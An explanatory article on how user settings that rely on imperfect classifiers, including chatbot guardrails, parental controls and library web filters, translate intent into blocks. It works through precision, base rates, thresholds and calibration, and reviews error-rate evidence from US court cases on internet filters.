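# User controls over AI that depend on imperfect classifiers: how well they follow intent, and how to audit them

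## How does a user's setting become a classifier's decision, and what counts as an error?

Many of the settings that control what a computer system shows, says or blocks depend on a classifier, a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that estimates whether an item belongs to a category. Examples include spam folders, web filters in schools and libraries, "sensitive content" switches on social media, and many of the safety settings on AI chatbots. In chatbots, the classifier is often a guardrail model, a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. Someone picks a setting once, and the classifier then makes thousands of decisions, most of which that person will never look at.

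The setter is the person or body that picks the setting, such as a user, parent, school, library or software developer. The affected user is the person whose requests or content the control acts on, and may not be the setter. A control has high fidelity when its decisions closely match those the setter would have made on the same items. A control with an accurate classifier can still have low fidelity, because the classifier may detect a different category from the one the setter had in mind.

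### From a wish to a blocked message

Suppose a parent turns on a setting called "reduce sexual content" in a chatbot that their thirteen-year-old uses. The parent doesn't want the chatbot to produce erotic stories or sexual role-play, but does want it to give the child straight answers about puberty, contraception and consent. Several steps separate what the parent wants from what the child sees, and most of them happen inside the provider's company.

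Parents' wishes vary more than an on/off setting can express. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them up to twelve simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to refuse or remove something in at least one exchange. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for instance by explaining a risk. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and sixteen wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help. Parents with the same worry about the same exchange proposed different remedies. What parents want depends largely on why the child is asking, which nobody knows when the parent chooses a setting.

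The setting has to summarize all that in a few words. ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is a single switch. According to OpenAI's help page *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, it covers graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, along with other material unsuitable for the user's age. A parent who wants to reduce only sexual role-play must either reduce everything else on the list too or leave the switch off.

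The label refers to a category definition, the written or implicit rule for what the classifier should detect. In setting this rule, someone at the provider decides whether contraception counts as sexual content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's moderation classifier sorted sexual content into four grades: content involving minors, content showing acts that could be illegal in real life, other erotic content, and non-erotic or contextual material such as medical information and sex education. The last grade counted as acceptable, which would suit the parent in the example. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation system that grades content by severity, puts educational resources about sexual wellness in its sexual-content category at level 1, for low risk of harm. Two products built on these definitions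 could show the same label in their settings menus but treat a page about contraception differently.

Definitions also have to be more detailed than most people choosing a setting would imagine. The image policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has separate rules for explicit imagery, suggestive imagery and suggestive cartoons. A nude cartoon human with a tail falls under the cartoon rule, or under the explicit rule if the character is having sex.

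Sometimes a category's label misleads users about what it covers. In *American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002), a case about public libraries, a federal court examined four leading web filters and described their categories. N2H2's filter had a category named "Sex", which covered only depictions of sexual activity that were not intended to arouse, and a separate category for pornography. A library that selected only "Sex" in order to block pornography would have blocked the wrong material.

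Next, people apply the definition to examples, and their labels become the training data. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, which produced inconsistent labels that interfered with the model's training. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and kept revising its instructions, but mislabelled examples still got into the training data. Carelessness explains only part of this, since in earlier hate speech research that Markov and colleagues cite, the researchers, amateur annotators and experts agreed only 14% of the time. The labels do not include the parent's own sense of where flirtation turns into something worse.

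The classifier learns from the labels to turn a message into a score, normally between 0 and 1. It learns whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, including some unrelated to the definition. OpenAI's classifier could give a text a higher sexual score because it contained the word "her", and a higher hate score because it contained "gay". An earlier version classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence.

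The system blocks a message only if its score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A message that scores 0.55 gets through if the threshold is 0.8 but is blocked if it is 0.5. In the parent's case, the provider chose the threshold, and the settings page does not show it.

After the classifier decides, the system can refuse, delete, warn, answer more carefully or alert someone. When OpenAI's switch is on, the company promises only that ChatGPT "may respond more cautiously", and doesn't guarantee that every response will be appropriate. Even when the classification is correct, the action may not match what the user intended. Driscoll and colleagues showed parents an exchange in which a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot declined to help. One parent pointed out that the question could be read in more than one way, and that a refusal without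 any context made the system look broken.

### Two ways for a block to be wrong

The chatbot might refuse to tell the thirteen-year-old how a condom works, even though the parent didn't mean to block such questions. If the provider's definition excludes sex education, as OpenAI's did in 2022, this error is a misapplication, meaning that the classifier got its own definition wrong. It perhaps scored the question high because of its vocabulary. If the definition includes sex education, the classifier worked as built, and the error is a mismatch between the definition and what the parent meant.

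Misapplication and mismatch look the same to the child, who sees a refusal either way, but they need different fixes. More and better training data reduces misapplication but doesn't fix mismatch, and can even make its effects worse. If the classifier's definition covers sex education, a perfect classifier would refuse the condom question every time, while a less accurate one would occasionally let it through.

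In an early measurement, David Biek, head librarian at the main public library in Tacoma, Washington, took a random sample of 786 of the 3,733 blocks that the library's filter made in October 2000. He checked each page against the filter company's category definitions and the library's policy on internet use. About 2% of the blocks were wrong by the company's definitions, and 4% were wrong by the library's policy. If the pages that failed the company's standard also failed the library's, then roughly half of the library's wrong blocks were mismatches, in which the filter applied the company's definitions correctly but blocked a page that the library's policy allowed. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the margin of error was about three percentage points either way and, as Becker complained, Biek kept no raw data that anyone could check, but the filter's error rate still depended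 on which standard he used.

The same thing happens in comparisons between classifiers. Markov and colleagues tested OpenAI's model against Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. OpenAI's model did better in every category they could compare on a test set that followed OpenAI's definitions. Perspective did better in four of five categories on a set of comments published by its maker, Jigsaw. The researchers took this as a sign of how much the match between definitions matters. A provider who tests a classifier against the provider's own labels therefore measures misapplication but not mismatch. A parent who reads that the filter is "95% accurate" learns only how well it follows the provider's definitions, which the parent has never seen.

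### Who sets the control and who lives with it

An adult who turns on ChatGPT's sensitive-content switch for personal use is also the person it affects, so they can notice an annoying refusal and turn the switch off again. Errors can still go unnoticed in controls like this, because users don't know about posts they were never shown.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager manages the setting, which the teenager can see but not change. The parent has no access to the conversations. The parent could therefore correct a wrong refusal but would have to hear about it from the teenager, who has obvious reasons not to report that the chatbot refused to answer a question about sex. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. Unlinking, however, removes all of the parent's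 controls, including the ones that worked.

Other people have even less say. Members of some school and company workspaces cannot change the switch, because an administrator has set it for everyone. In the library case, Congress had made filters a condition of certain federal subsidies, and libraries chose which categories to block for their patrons. Filter companies treated their lists of blocked sites as trade secrets, so libraries picking categories, in Becker's words, "do not really know what they are blocking".

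When one person imposes a control on another, measuring its fidelity to the setter's intent also doesn't establish whether it is fair to the affected user. A control can follow a parent's intent perfectly and still deny a sixteen-year-old information they need.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that the setter's intent is clear and the definition matches it, so that misapplication is the only worry. The chatbot handles 10,000 messages, of which 1% are sexual in the sense that the parent meant. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Every message falls into one of four cells:

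| | In the category | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 correct blocks | 495 wrong blocks | 590 |
| Let through | 5 misses | 9,405 correct passes | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the category, which in the table is 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those items that the system blocked, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocked, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked items that belong to the category, 95 of 590, or about 16%. About five in six blocks are therefore wrong, even though the classifier misses only 5% of the items it should block and blocks only 5% of the acceptable ones.

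The reason is that acceptable messages outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of them is still a large number. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same classifier has a precision of 95% at a base rate of 50%, which is common in test sets, and 68% at a base rate of 10%. A 1% base rate is realistic. Markov and colleagues found that 1.49% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was sexual content, which would give the example's classifier a precision of about 22%. Self-harm made up 0.09%, so a self-harm classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would be right in about one alarm out of sixty.

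Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show this drop with a real classifier for malicious email. Its precision was 0.992 on a test set in which about half the emails were malicious. When they removed malicious emails until only 2% of the set was malicious, the same classifier's precision fell to 0.707. In an office that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, a false positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to human reviewers every day. If the true rate is 1.5%, a difference that a balanced test would hardly show, reviewers receive about 750.

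Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is misleading here because the filter in the table scores 95%, while a filter that blocked nothing would score 99%.

Overblocking means blocking items that the system should have let through, and underblocking means letting through items that it should have blocked. A percentage for either is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. The 495 wrong blocks are 5% of acceptable messages and 84% of blocked ones, and both figures get called the overblocking rate. The court in the library case used the second kind. Its expert on automated classification, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, gave the example of a database of 1,000 animal pictures. If a system returns 100 pictures as dogs and 80 really are dogs, its precision is 80%, and the court called this a 20% rate of overblocking. If the database holds 200 dogs in all, the system has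 found 80 of them, so its recall is 40%. The 20 wrong pictures are only 2.5% of the 800 that do not show dogs, which is the first kind of rate.

The choice of denominator can also make misses look rare. Becker describes a filter that should block ten of 1,010 websites but fails to block two of them. Dividing those two by the ten it should have blocked gives an underblocking rate of 20%. Dividing them by all the sites the filter let through, as one of the government's experts had done with real library records, gives 0.2%.

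A user who finds a precision of 16% intolerable can ask for a stricter threshold. To raise precision to 50% at a 1% base rate, with recall still at 95%, the false positive rate has to fall from 5% to just under 1%. But raising the threshold usually lowers recall. The court illustrated the tradeoff with a crude text filter. If the filter blocks every page containing the word "sex", it misses little but blocks a great deal of harmless material. If it blocks only pages with the phrase "free pictures of people having sex", it blocks less harmless material but misses more of what it should catch. A filter can easily avoid overblocking altogether by blocking only one known pornographic site, or avoid underblocking altogether by permitting only the Sesame Street site.

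Modern detectors face the same trade-off: reducing false positives makes them miss more, sometimes much more, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety and hallucination detectors. With its false positive rate held to 1%, one 32-billion-parameter model caught on average only 24% to 36% of the items it should have caught, depending on how the researchers ran it. At 3%, it caught about half. Bista and colleagues asked two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to rate emails. A stricter setting cut Claude's false positive rate from 4% to 0.8% and its recall from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, the stricter setting cut recall from 89% to 56%.

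### How small error rates add up

A false positive rate that is negligible for a single message can make a wrong block likely over many messages. At a rate of 0.5%, a user who sends 200 acceptable messages, perhaps over a few weeks, has about a 63% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.995^200). At the 5% rate from the table, at least one is practically certain. To keep the chance below 5%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or one acceptable message in 3,900.

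This calculation treats each message as independent, but real messages come in runs on the same topic. A teenager worried about a late period asks several questions in a row with much the same vocabulary, and if the first one triggers the classifier, the next few probably will too. Another teenager asks about algebra all month and never comes near the threshold.

A false positive rate of 0.5% averages one wrong block per 200 messages however the errors are distributed, but the distribution affects which users get them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one user in ten has a false positive rate of 5% and the other nine have none. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but only about 10% of users ever see a wrong block in their 200 messages, against the 63% expected if errors were independent, and those who do see about ten each. A single false positive rate for the whole population can't show this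 concentration. Markov and colleagues found that scores rise at words such as "her" and "gay", which is a likely cause of it.

### Where the threshold should sit

If scores meant what they appear to mean, choosing a threshold would be a short piece of algebra. Let p be the probability that a message belongs to the category. Let cFP be the cost of a wrong block and cFN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × cFN. Blocking is the better choice when

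(1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN

and, after collecting the terms in p, this becomes

p ≥ cFP ÷ (cFP + cFN)

The threshold depends only on how much worse the user considers one kind of error than the other. A parent of a seven-year-old might think a miss nine times worse than a wrong block. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the system should block even a message that is 90% likely to be harmless, because the parent has in effect accepted nine wrong blocks for each catch. An adult who uses the chatbot for research on sexual health might think a wrong block four times worse than a miss, which puts the threshold at 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. A message with a 0.5 probability of being harmful should therefore reach the adult but not the child. Neither user has chosen the wrong setting, so no single default would suit them both.

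The costs are estimates made by the person who chooses the setting. When that person is a parent, much of the harm from a wrong block falls on the child. A parent who never sees those blocks will tend to set cFP, the cost of a wrong block, too low.

The rule holds only for calibrated scores, meaning scores that work as probabilities, so that 80% of all the messages that score 0.8 belong to the category. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to nine guardrail models on twelve sets of examples. The average error exceeded 10% for every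 model. The models tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to slip past safeguards, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. The paper left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. The algebra above therefore doesn't justify setting such a service's threshold at 0.1.

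Newer guardrail models do better, but unevenly. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a calibration error of about 9% for their own model and 14% for the established Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail model that outputs only a label, with an error of 4.3%, which a simple correction reduces to 1.5%. The paper also tested a guardrail model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of that model's scores were either zero or one. This leaves almost no intermediate scores for a threshold to separate, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

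Calibration also depends on the base rate. Scores that are accurate probabilities on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad messages are far too high for traffic in which 1% are bad. By Bayes' rule, if the bad messages look the same in both places, a score of 0.5 on the balanced set corresponds to a real probability of 0.01. To act at a real probability of 0.1, the anxious parent's system would need a threshold of about 0.92 on the balanced scale, and the researcher's threshold of 0.8 would become 0.9975. The formula Lek and colleagues use to convert their model's scores into probabilities, for example, assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common.

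### What a slider can express

Few products ask users to enter a number for how much worse one error is than the other. Some instead offer a slider with steps such as low, medium and high, and in the simplest design each step sets a threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.1 for high. Low then suits the health researcher, high suits the parent of the seven-year-old, and medium suits someone who minds both errors equally. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a wrong block would want 0.33, but must choose 0.5 or 0.1. The slider is coarse, but it does let users express how they weigh one error against the other, which varies from person to person. In a study by Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 37 people without programming experience built their own comment filters, and some cared more about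 precision while others cared more about recall.

Moving the slider cannot change the order in which the classifier ranks messages. For the parent of the thirteen-year-old, a frank answer about contraception might score 0.7 while the opening lines of a sexual role-play score 0.4. The parent wants to allow the answer and block the role-play, but any threshold low enough to block the role-play also blocks the answer. The parent may well conclude that the filter is badly made, even though it is following its definition faithfully. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that when a tool lets people adjust only their sensitivity to ready-made categories, such as racism or misogyny, it fails those who define a category differently or have a new one in mind.

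Separate sliders for role-play and for sexual information would solve this parent's problem, but they would make the settings page longer and require two accurate definitions. They still wouldn't let a parent choose what the chatbot does with a flagged request. A parent who wants it to ask "why do you want to know?" before it refuses can't select that, because the slider positions only change how readily the chatbot refuses.

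Some steps on a slider may also have no effect. When Bista and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on emails, it used only eleven different scores, none of them between 0.3 and 0.7. A slider with steps at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have blocked the same emails at every step.

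## How often did web filters err when they were tested?

Much of the evidence on how often filters err comes from two trials in which the US government had opposite interests. In 2002 it was defending the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which made filters a condition of certain library subsidies, so it had reason to show that filters worked well. In 2006 it was defending the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which would have punished commercial websites for letting minors see sexual material. Filters at home were the obvious alternative to that law, so the government now had reason to show their faults. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped to challenge both laws, had reason to show the faults of filters in the first trial and that they worked well in the second.

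### How companies built their lists

The filters in the 2002 case mostly relied on decisions made in advance. When a library patron asked for a page, the software blocked it if its address was on a list under a category that the library had turned on. Becker found that three leading companies had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses. Search engines could reach about two billion web pages, and people were adding 1.5 million a day.

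The companies first collected addresses that might belong in a category, a step called harvesting. They typed keywords into search engines, went through web directories and newly registered domain names, bought lists, and studied logs of the pages their customers' users had visited. Software then followed the links on those pages to find more. Links tend to lead back to the same places, so if the first 1,000 sites yielded 500 new adult sites, the next 1,000 might yield only 250. Search engines had indexed only about half of the pages they could in principle reach, and they searched only text, so a keyword search would miss a page of explicit photographs without any words.

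Some companies then sorted the pages they had collected with keyword software or with classifiers trained on labelled pages. People also reviewed most of the pages. One company received 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day and let software alone decide 2% to 3% of them. The companies had between eight and a few dozen reviewers each, so the reviewers must have worked in a hurry. If 24 people share 20,000 pages in an eight-hour day, they have about 35 seconds for each page. Becker expected reviewers to make errors because they were bored or rushed, or because they blocked doubtful pages to be safe.

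Filter companies put many pages on their lists without anyone having looked at them. To save time, they often judged a whole site by its home page and gave every page below it the same category. Sometimes they judged a whole site by one part of it. N2H2 classed everything in Salon, an online magazine of news and culture, as "Sex, Profanity" because the magazine ran a regular column about sex. Companies also blocked numeric internet addresses, although hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites could share one. They blocked translation services and stored copies of old pages because people could use these to get around the filter. They seldom reviewed a page again unless someone asked, so when a site closed and its numeric address passed to a new owner, the new site could still be blocked.

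### What library logs showed

Cory Finnell, a data consultant who had spent more than a year developing a reporting tool for N2H2, testified for the government. He and three helpers visited the sites that filters had blocked in three public libraries and compared each one with the filter company's own definition of the category.

| Library | Filter | Period in 2001 | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share wrong | 95% interval |
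|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington | Cyber Patrol | August | 783 | 53 | 6.34% | 4.69–7.99% |
| Westerville, Ohio | Websense | 1–3 October | 158 | 27 | 14.59% | 9.51–19.68% |
| Greenville, South Carolina | N2H2 | 2–15 August | 1,520 | 87 | 5.41% | 4.33–6.55% |

The percentages are shares of blocked sites, so Cyber Patrol's precision at Tacoma was about 94%. For Greenville, Becker gives a total of 1,674 sites, but the right and wrong blocks add up to 1,607, and the 5.41% is a share of that smaller number. The other 67 may be sites that Finnell's team could not open, since it could not open 59 sites at Tacoma.

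The court accepted these figures only as minimums. Patrons knew that the libraries used filters and may have stayed away from borderline sites, where a filter is most likely to err. Finnell also kept no copies of the pages. At trial, the plaintiffs produced screenshots of harmless material from sites he had counted as correct blocks. He answered that the sites must have changed since his study, and nobody could check. His method also seems lenient because he judged whole sites. If one section of a site fitted the category, he could count a block on any of its pages as correct, which would hide the errors that come from giving a whole site one category.

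Finnell counted each site once, however many times patrons tried to open it. Tacoma's filter blocked 2,812 requests to 895 sites that August. Becker objected that counting sites understated how often the filters had wrongly blocked patrons. It does understate the number of wrongly blocked requests, but not necessarily the rate. If patrons kept returning to pornographic sites and gave up on other blocked sites after one attempt, less than 6.34% of all blocked requests would have been blocked wrongly.

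Biek's study of the same library is consistent with this. He sampled individual blocks instead of sites and found that 2% were wrong by the company's definitions. The filter and the blocked categories were the same as in Finnell's study, ten months later. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error for a rate of 2% in a sample of 786 is less than one percentage point. Biek reported a margin of about three points, which matches the formula for a rate of 50%. The difference in counting may explain part of the gap, but the two teams may also have read the definitions differently, and neither kept the pages.

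The filters looked far more accurate when judged by complaints than when tested. Westerville had received fewer than ten requests to unblock a site since 1999, although Finnell found 27 wrongly blocked sites in three days. Greenville had received 28 requests since August 2000, compared with 87 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks. Becker concluded that patrons were reluctant to ask a librarian.

Other accounts of Finnell's work give different figures. *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (Reed, 2007), the ruling that followed the 2006 trial, gives his three intervals as 4.69% to 7.99%, 5.25% to 11.03%, and 6.92% to 9.36%. Only the first matches the table. The other two have the same midpoint, 8.14%, which would be unlikely for two different filters. A list of findings from the ACLU's side of the 2002 case gives his range as 7% to 15%. Becker's figures are the safest to use because they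 come with the underlying counts.

The court gave little weight to two other studies because their lists of websites were not random samples and did not necessarily resemble what library patrons read. Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the plaintiffs, used 50 random pages from a search engine, 50 from searches for terms such as "yahoo", "sex" and "MP3", and 100 from organizations and subjects he selected, including gambling, hate speech and abortion. Chris Lemmons, a government expert, typed explicit phrases into Google and followed links until he had 197 sites that the filters should block. He used the same method with terms such as "safe sex" and "pregnant" to find sites that the filters might block by mistake.

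Lemmons's list of explicit sites would also make the filter's recall look better than it was. The filter companies had compiled their own lists in much the same way, so his keyword searches would tend to find sites that the companies had already found. Explicit sites that keyword searches do not reach would be missing from both the filter and the test.

### Counting the misses

Finnell also estimated how much the filters missed. In Westerville, he found that the filter should have blocked one of the 159 sites it let through (0.6%). In Greenville, it should have blocked three of 254 (1.2%). The court rejected both estimates, mainly because of the denominators he used.

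Finnell divided the misses by all the sites in his sample that the filter let through. In Becker's example of 1,010 websites, this method turns two misses into a miss rate of 0.2%, although the filter missed 20% of the explicit sites. The rate falls whenever people visit more harmless sites. If patrons in the example visit another 100,000 of them, it drops to 0.002%, but the filter still misses one explicit site in five.

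For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing from Greenville's 1.2% alone about how much the filter caught. The filter correctly blocked 1,520 sites. If patrons also visited 12,800 sites that it let through, 1.2% of those would be about 150 misses, and the filter's recall would be 91%. If they visited 128,000 such sites, there would be about 1,500 misses, and recall would be 50%.

The court's preferred method was to sample from all the sites patrons had requested, blocked or not, pick out those that belonged in the category, and count how many of them the filter had blocked. This takes much more work because such sites are rare. If 1% of sites are explicit, a sample of 254 contains two or three of them, and a researcher who wants 100 would have to check about 10,000 sites.

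### A search for wrong blocks

*Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* describes a search for wrongly blocked pages that Edelman, then a Harvard undergraduate, carried out for the plaintiffs. He took addresses from the Yahoo directory, concentrating on categories far from sex, such as Government, and added pages that Google listed as related. Between February and October 2001 he ran more than 500,000 addresses through four filters that he had set to block sexual and adult content. Of these, 6,777 were blocked by at least one filter. N2H2 blocked 4,961, Websense 2,188, Cyber Patrol 1,982 and SmartFilter 1,590. Unlike Finnell, Edelman archived the blocked pages, all within 48 hours of testing them.

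A Yahoo listing under Government suggests, but does not prove, that blocking a site for nudity is a mistake. Joseph Janes, who taught at the University of Washington's Information School, had 16 reviewers look at a random sample of the blocked sites. The reviewers, most of them current or former students of the school, judged whether a librarian would either want each site in a library or refer a patron to it. Of 699 sites, 474 (67.8%) met this standard and 165 (23.6%) did not. The reviewers could not find the other 60.

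The government objected that the procedure favoured approving sites. Approval by both first-round reviewers was final, but if either rejected a site, someone else reviewed it and could approve it. Even allowing for this, the court accepted that the filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand pages on Edelman's list. Cyber Patrol's maker apparently agreed that its filter had made errors, since it later unblocked about 93% of the listed pages that the filter had blocked. Becker's examples include a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta, which N2H2 classed as pornography, and a Christian orphanage in Honduras, which Cyber Patrol classed as sexually explicit.

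Edelman and Janes's figures give a rough sense of scale but not an error rate for ordinary browsing, because Edelman chose pages on which errors would be easy to recognize, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had him add some sites and leave out others. If 67.8% of the 6,777 blocked pages were suitable for a library, at least one of the four filters wrongly blocked about 4,600 of the 500,000 pages he tested, or 0.9%. The rate for any single filter was lower.

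The court was more concerned with the total number of pages. Edelman had tested only one in 4,000 of the pages that search engines could reach. Becker concluded that the filters must have wrongly blocked many times as many pages as Edelman found, even if Edelman had picked the pages most likely to be wrongly blocked. A false positive rate below 1% is compatible with that conclusion, because 1% of two billion pages is 20 million.

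### The same filters on three kinds of sample

By 2006, many filters combined lists with software that analysed a page when the user requested it, and Reed found that they had improved. For the trial that year, the US Department of Justice commissioned a much larger test. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, designed it, and a team of consultants under Paul Mewett sorted the pages and ran the filters.

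Stark's notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, describe three sources for the pages. Some were random pages from Google's and MSN's search indexes. Others were the top ten results for a random sample of the about 1.3 billion searches people made on AOL, MSN and Yahoo in one week. The rest were the top ten results for 685 of the most popular searches.

Mewett's team looked at 63,105 working pages and classified 1,382 as adult entertainment and 60,833 as clean, meaning they had no nudity and no reference to sex. Stark measured wrong blocks only on samples of the clean pages. The rates of wrong blocking therefore exclude the other 890 pages, including some that showed nudity for artistic or educational reasons, where a filter would be more likely to make a mistake.

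Stark reports results for 15 combinations of filter and setting, and the table shows four of them. Each cell gives the share of explicit pages that the filter blocked (its recall), followed by the share of clean pages that it blocked (its false positive rate).

| Filter and setting | Random pages from MSN's index | Results of random searches | Results of popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, "Mature Teen" | 91.4% / 23.6% | 93.8% / 12.5% | 98.7% / 19.6% |
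| SafeEyes | 84.8% / 3.2% | 86.3% / 1.9% | 98.0% / 16.5% |
| Cyber Patrol, custom | 66.5% / 0.9% | 65.4% / 0.4% | 96.1% / 9.2% |
| Norton, custom | 45.8% / 0.4% | 56.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 2.9% |

On Google's index, AOL's figures were almost the same as on MSN's, at 91.1% and 22.6%.

All four filters blocked the highest share of explicit pages when those pages came from popular searches. Norton blocked fewer than half of the explicit pages in MSN's index but nine out of ten of those that popular searches returned. This is to be expected, since according to Reed, filter companies went through lists of the most popular websites to make sure they had covered them. Reed also accepted an estimate from the plaintiffs' expert, Lorrie Cranor, that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material. That estimate fits most of the filters' results on popular searches, but on random index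 pages only AOL's filter blocked more than 90%.

The table shows a trade-off between the two kinds of error, since AOL's filter blocked the most pages of every kind and Norton's the fewest. But some products balanced the two better than others. On MSN's index, SafeEyes blocked nearly as many explicit pages as AOL's filter did, but only about a seventh as many clean ones.

The share of blocked pages that were clean depended heavily on what people were looking at. Explicit pages made up 1.1% of the index samples, 1.7% of the results of random searches, and 14.1% of the results of popular searches. Stark calculated that AOL's filter would block 22 or 23 clean pages in the indexes for each explicit page it blocked, compared with 7.6 in random searches and 1.1 in popular ones. On the same setting, the filter's precision was therefore about 4%, 12% and 48%, respectively.

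Cyber Patrol's precision on MSN's index works out at about 45%, far below the 94% that Finnell found at Tacoma. With the same recall and false positive rate as on the index pages, it would reach 94% only if about 17% of all requested pages were explicit. Tacoma's patrons may have requested a lot of pornography, but the studies also differed in other ways. Finnell studied an older version of the filter and counted a block as correct if the site fitted the company's definition, while Stark's clean pages excluded anything that even mentioned sex.

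### When the filter was working as configured

Reed relied on Mewett's figures for misses but rejected those for wrong blocks, because Mewett had not always been able to set a filter to block only sexual material. AOL's filter, for example, let users choose only an age range, and the "Mature Teen" setting blocked violent content as well. If it blocked a violent but non-sexual page, the study counted that as a wrong block, even though the setting was meant to block such pages.

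Stark's figures partly support this explanation. Some of the highest rates of wrong blocking on index pages came from settings for an age group: 23% to 24% for AOL's, 19% to 22% for MSN's "Teen", and 12% to 13% for McAfee's "Young Teen". With custom settings, the Norton, Cyber Patrol and ContentProtect filters each wrongly blocked at most 1.4%. However, a broad age setting can't explain the results for MSN's "Pornography" setting, which blocked 10% of the clean pages from one index and 20% of those from the other.

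Mewett's total combined misapplications and mismatches without showing how many there were of each. Reed had good reason to reject it as a measure of how well the filters applied their own definitions. But a parent who installed AOL's filter only to block pornography would still have lost the violent pages, and could have restored them only by approving sites one at a time. For that parent, 23% may be a better measure of unwanted blocking than a figure that leaves those pages out.

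The evidence that filters blocked 95% of explicit material was not strong either. Stark pointed out that one study Cranor cited, by the Australian body NetAlert, used at most 30 web pages. Another, by the magazine Consumer Reports, used a convenience sample, meaning pages that were easy to collect.

### Filters in schools

EFF and Online Policy Group (2003) tested two filters, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl, on web pages related to schoolwork. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital rights organization, and the report argues against filters in schools. The researchers searched the web for phrases from the official curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, and checked nearly a million pages against the filters. The filters blocked between 0.5% and 5% of the search results with the least restrictive settings in common use, and 70% or more with the most restrictive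 settings. A school's choice of which categories to block could therefore matter far more than any error in sorting pages into them.

The researchers measured wrong blocks in several ways. Depending on the filter, the company had miscategorized between a third and a half of the blocked pages. For the categories that the companies recommended for complying with CIPA, the figure was 78% to 85%. The researchers also compared the blocked pages with the law itself, which covers only images that are obscene, show child pornography or are harmful to minors. EFF (2003) reports that, by their reading, 291 of 294 pages blocked by N2H2 and 315 of 324 blocked by SurfControl fell outside the law, so 97% to 99% of blocks were wrong by this standard. The printed margins of error, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, should be about 1.2 and 1.8 for samples of this size, but the correction hardly changes the result.

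In many of these blocks, the filter had applied its own categories correctly. The samples included pages from categories that had no connection with the law, such as "Free Pages", which covers sites on free web hosts. N2H2 blocked a school's page about its community partners because the page was on a free host. SurfControl, however, made a mistake when it classed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit. The researchers wondered whether the word "period" had caused it.

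Even by the companies' own categories, these error rates are many times higher than the 5% that Finnell found for N2H2 at Greenville. Much of the difference probably comes from the base rate, since searches for curriculum topics hardly ever return pornography. When the researchers searched the unblocked pages for sexual words and checked the most likely pages, they found only nine that the law would probably cover. This method would have missed pages with pictures and no text, but the result suggests that there were few such pages for the filters to catch.

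### Whose websites should a test include?

Experts disagreed about samples again in *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District*, before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington. Library patrons and a gun-rights group challenged the FortiGuard filter used in 28 mostly small libraries. Bennett Haselton studied the filter's errors on a random sample of all internet domains. The library hired Paul Resnick, a University of Michigan professor who had earlier measured filters' errors on health sites, to review Haselton's study.

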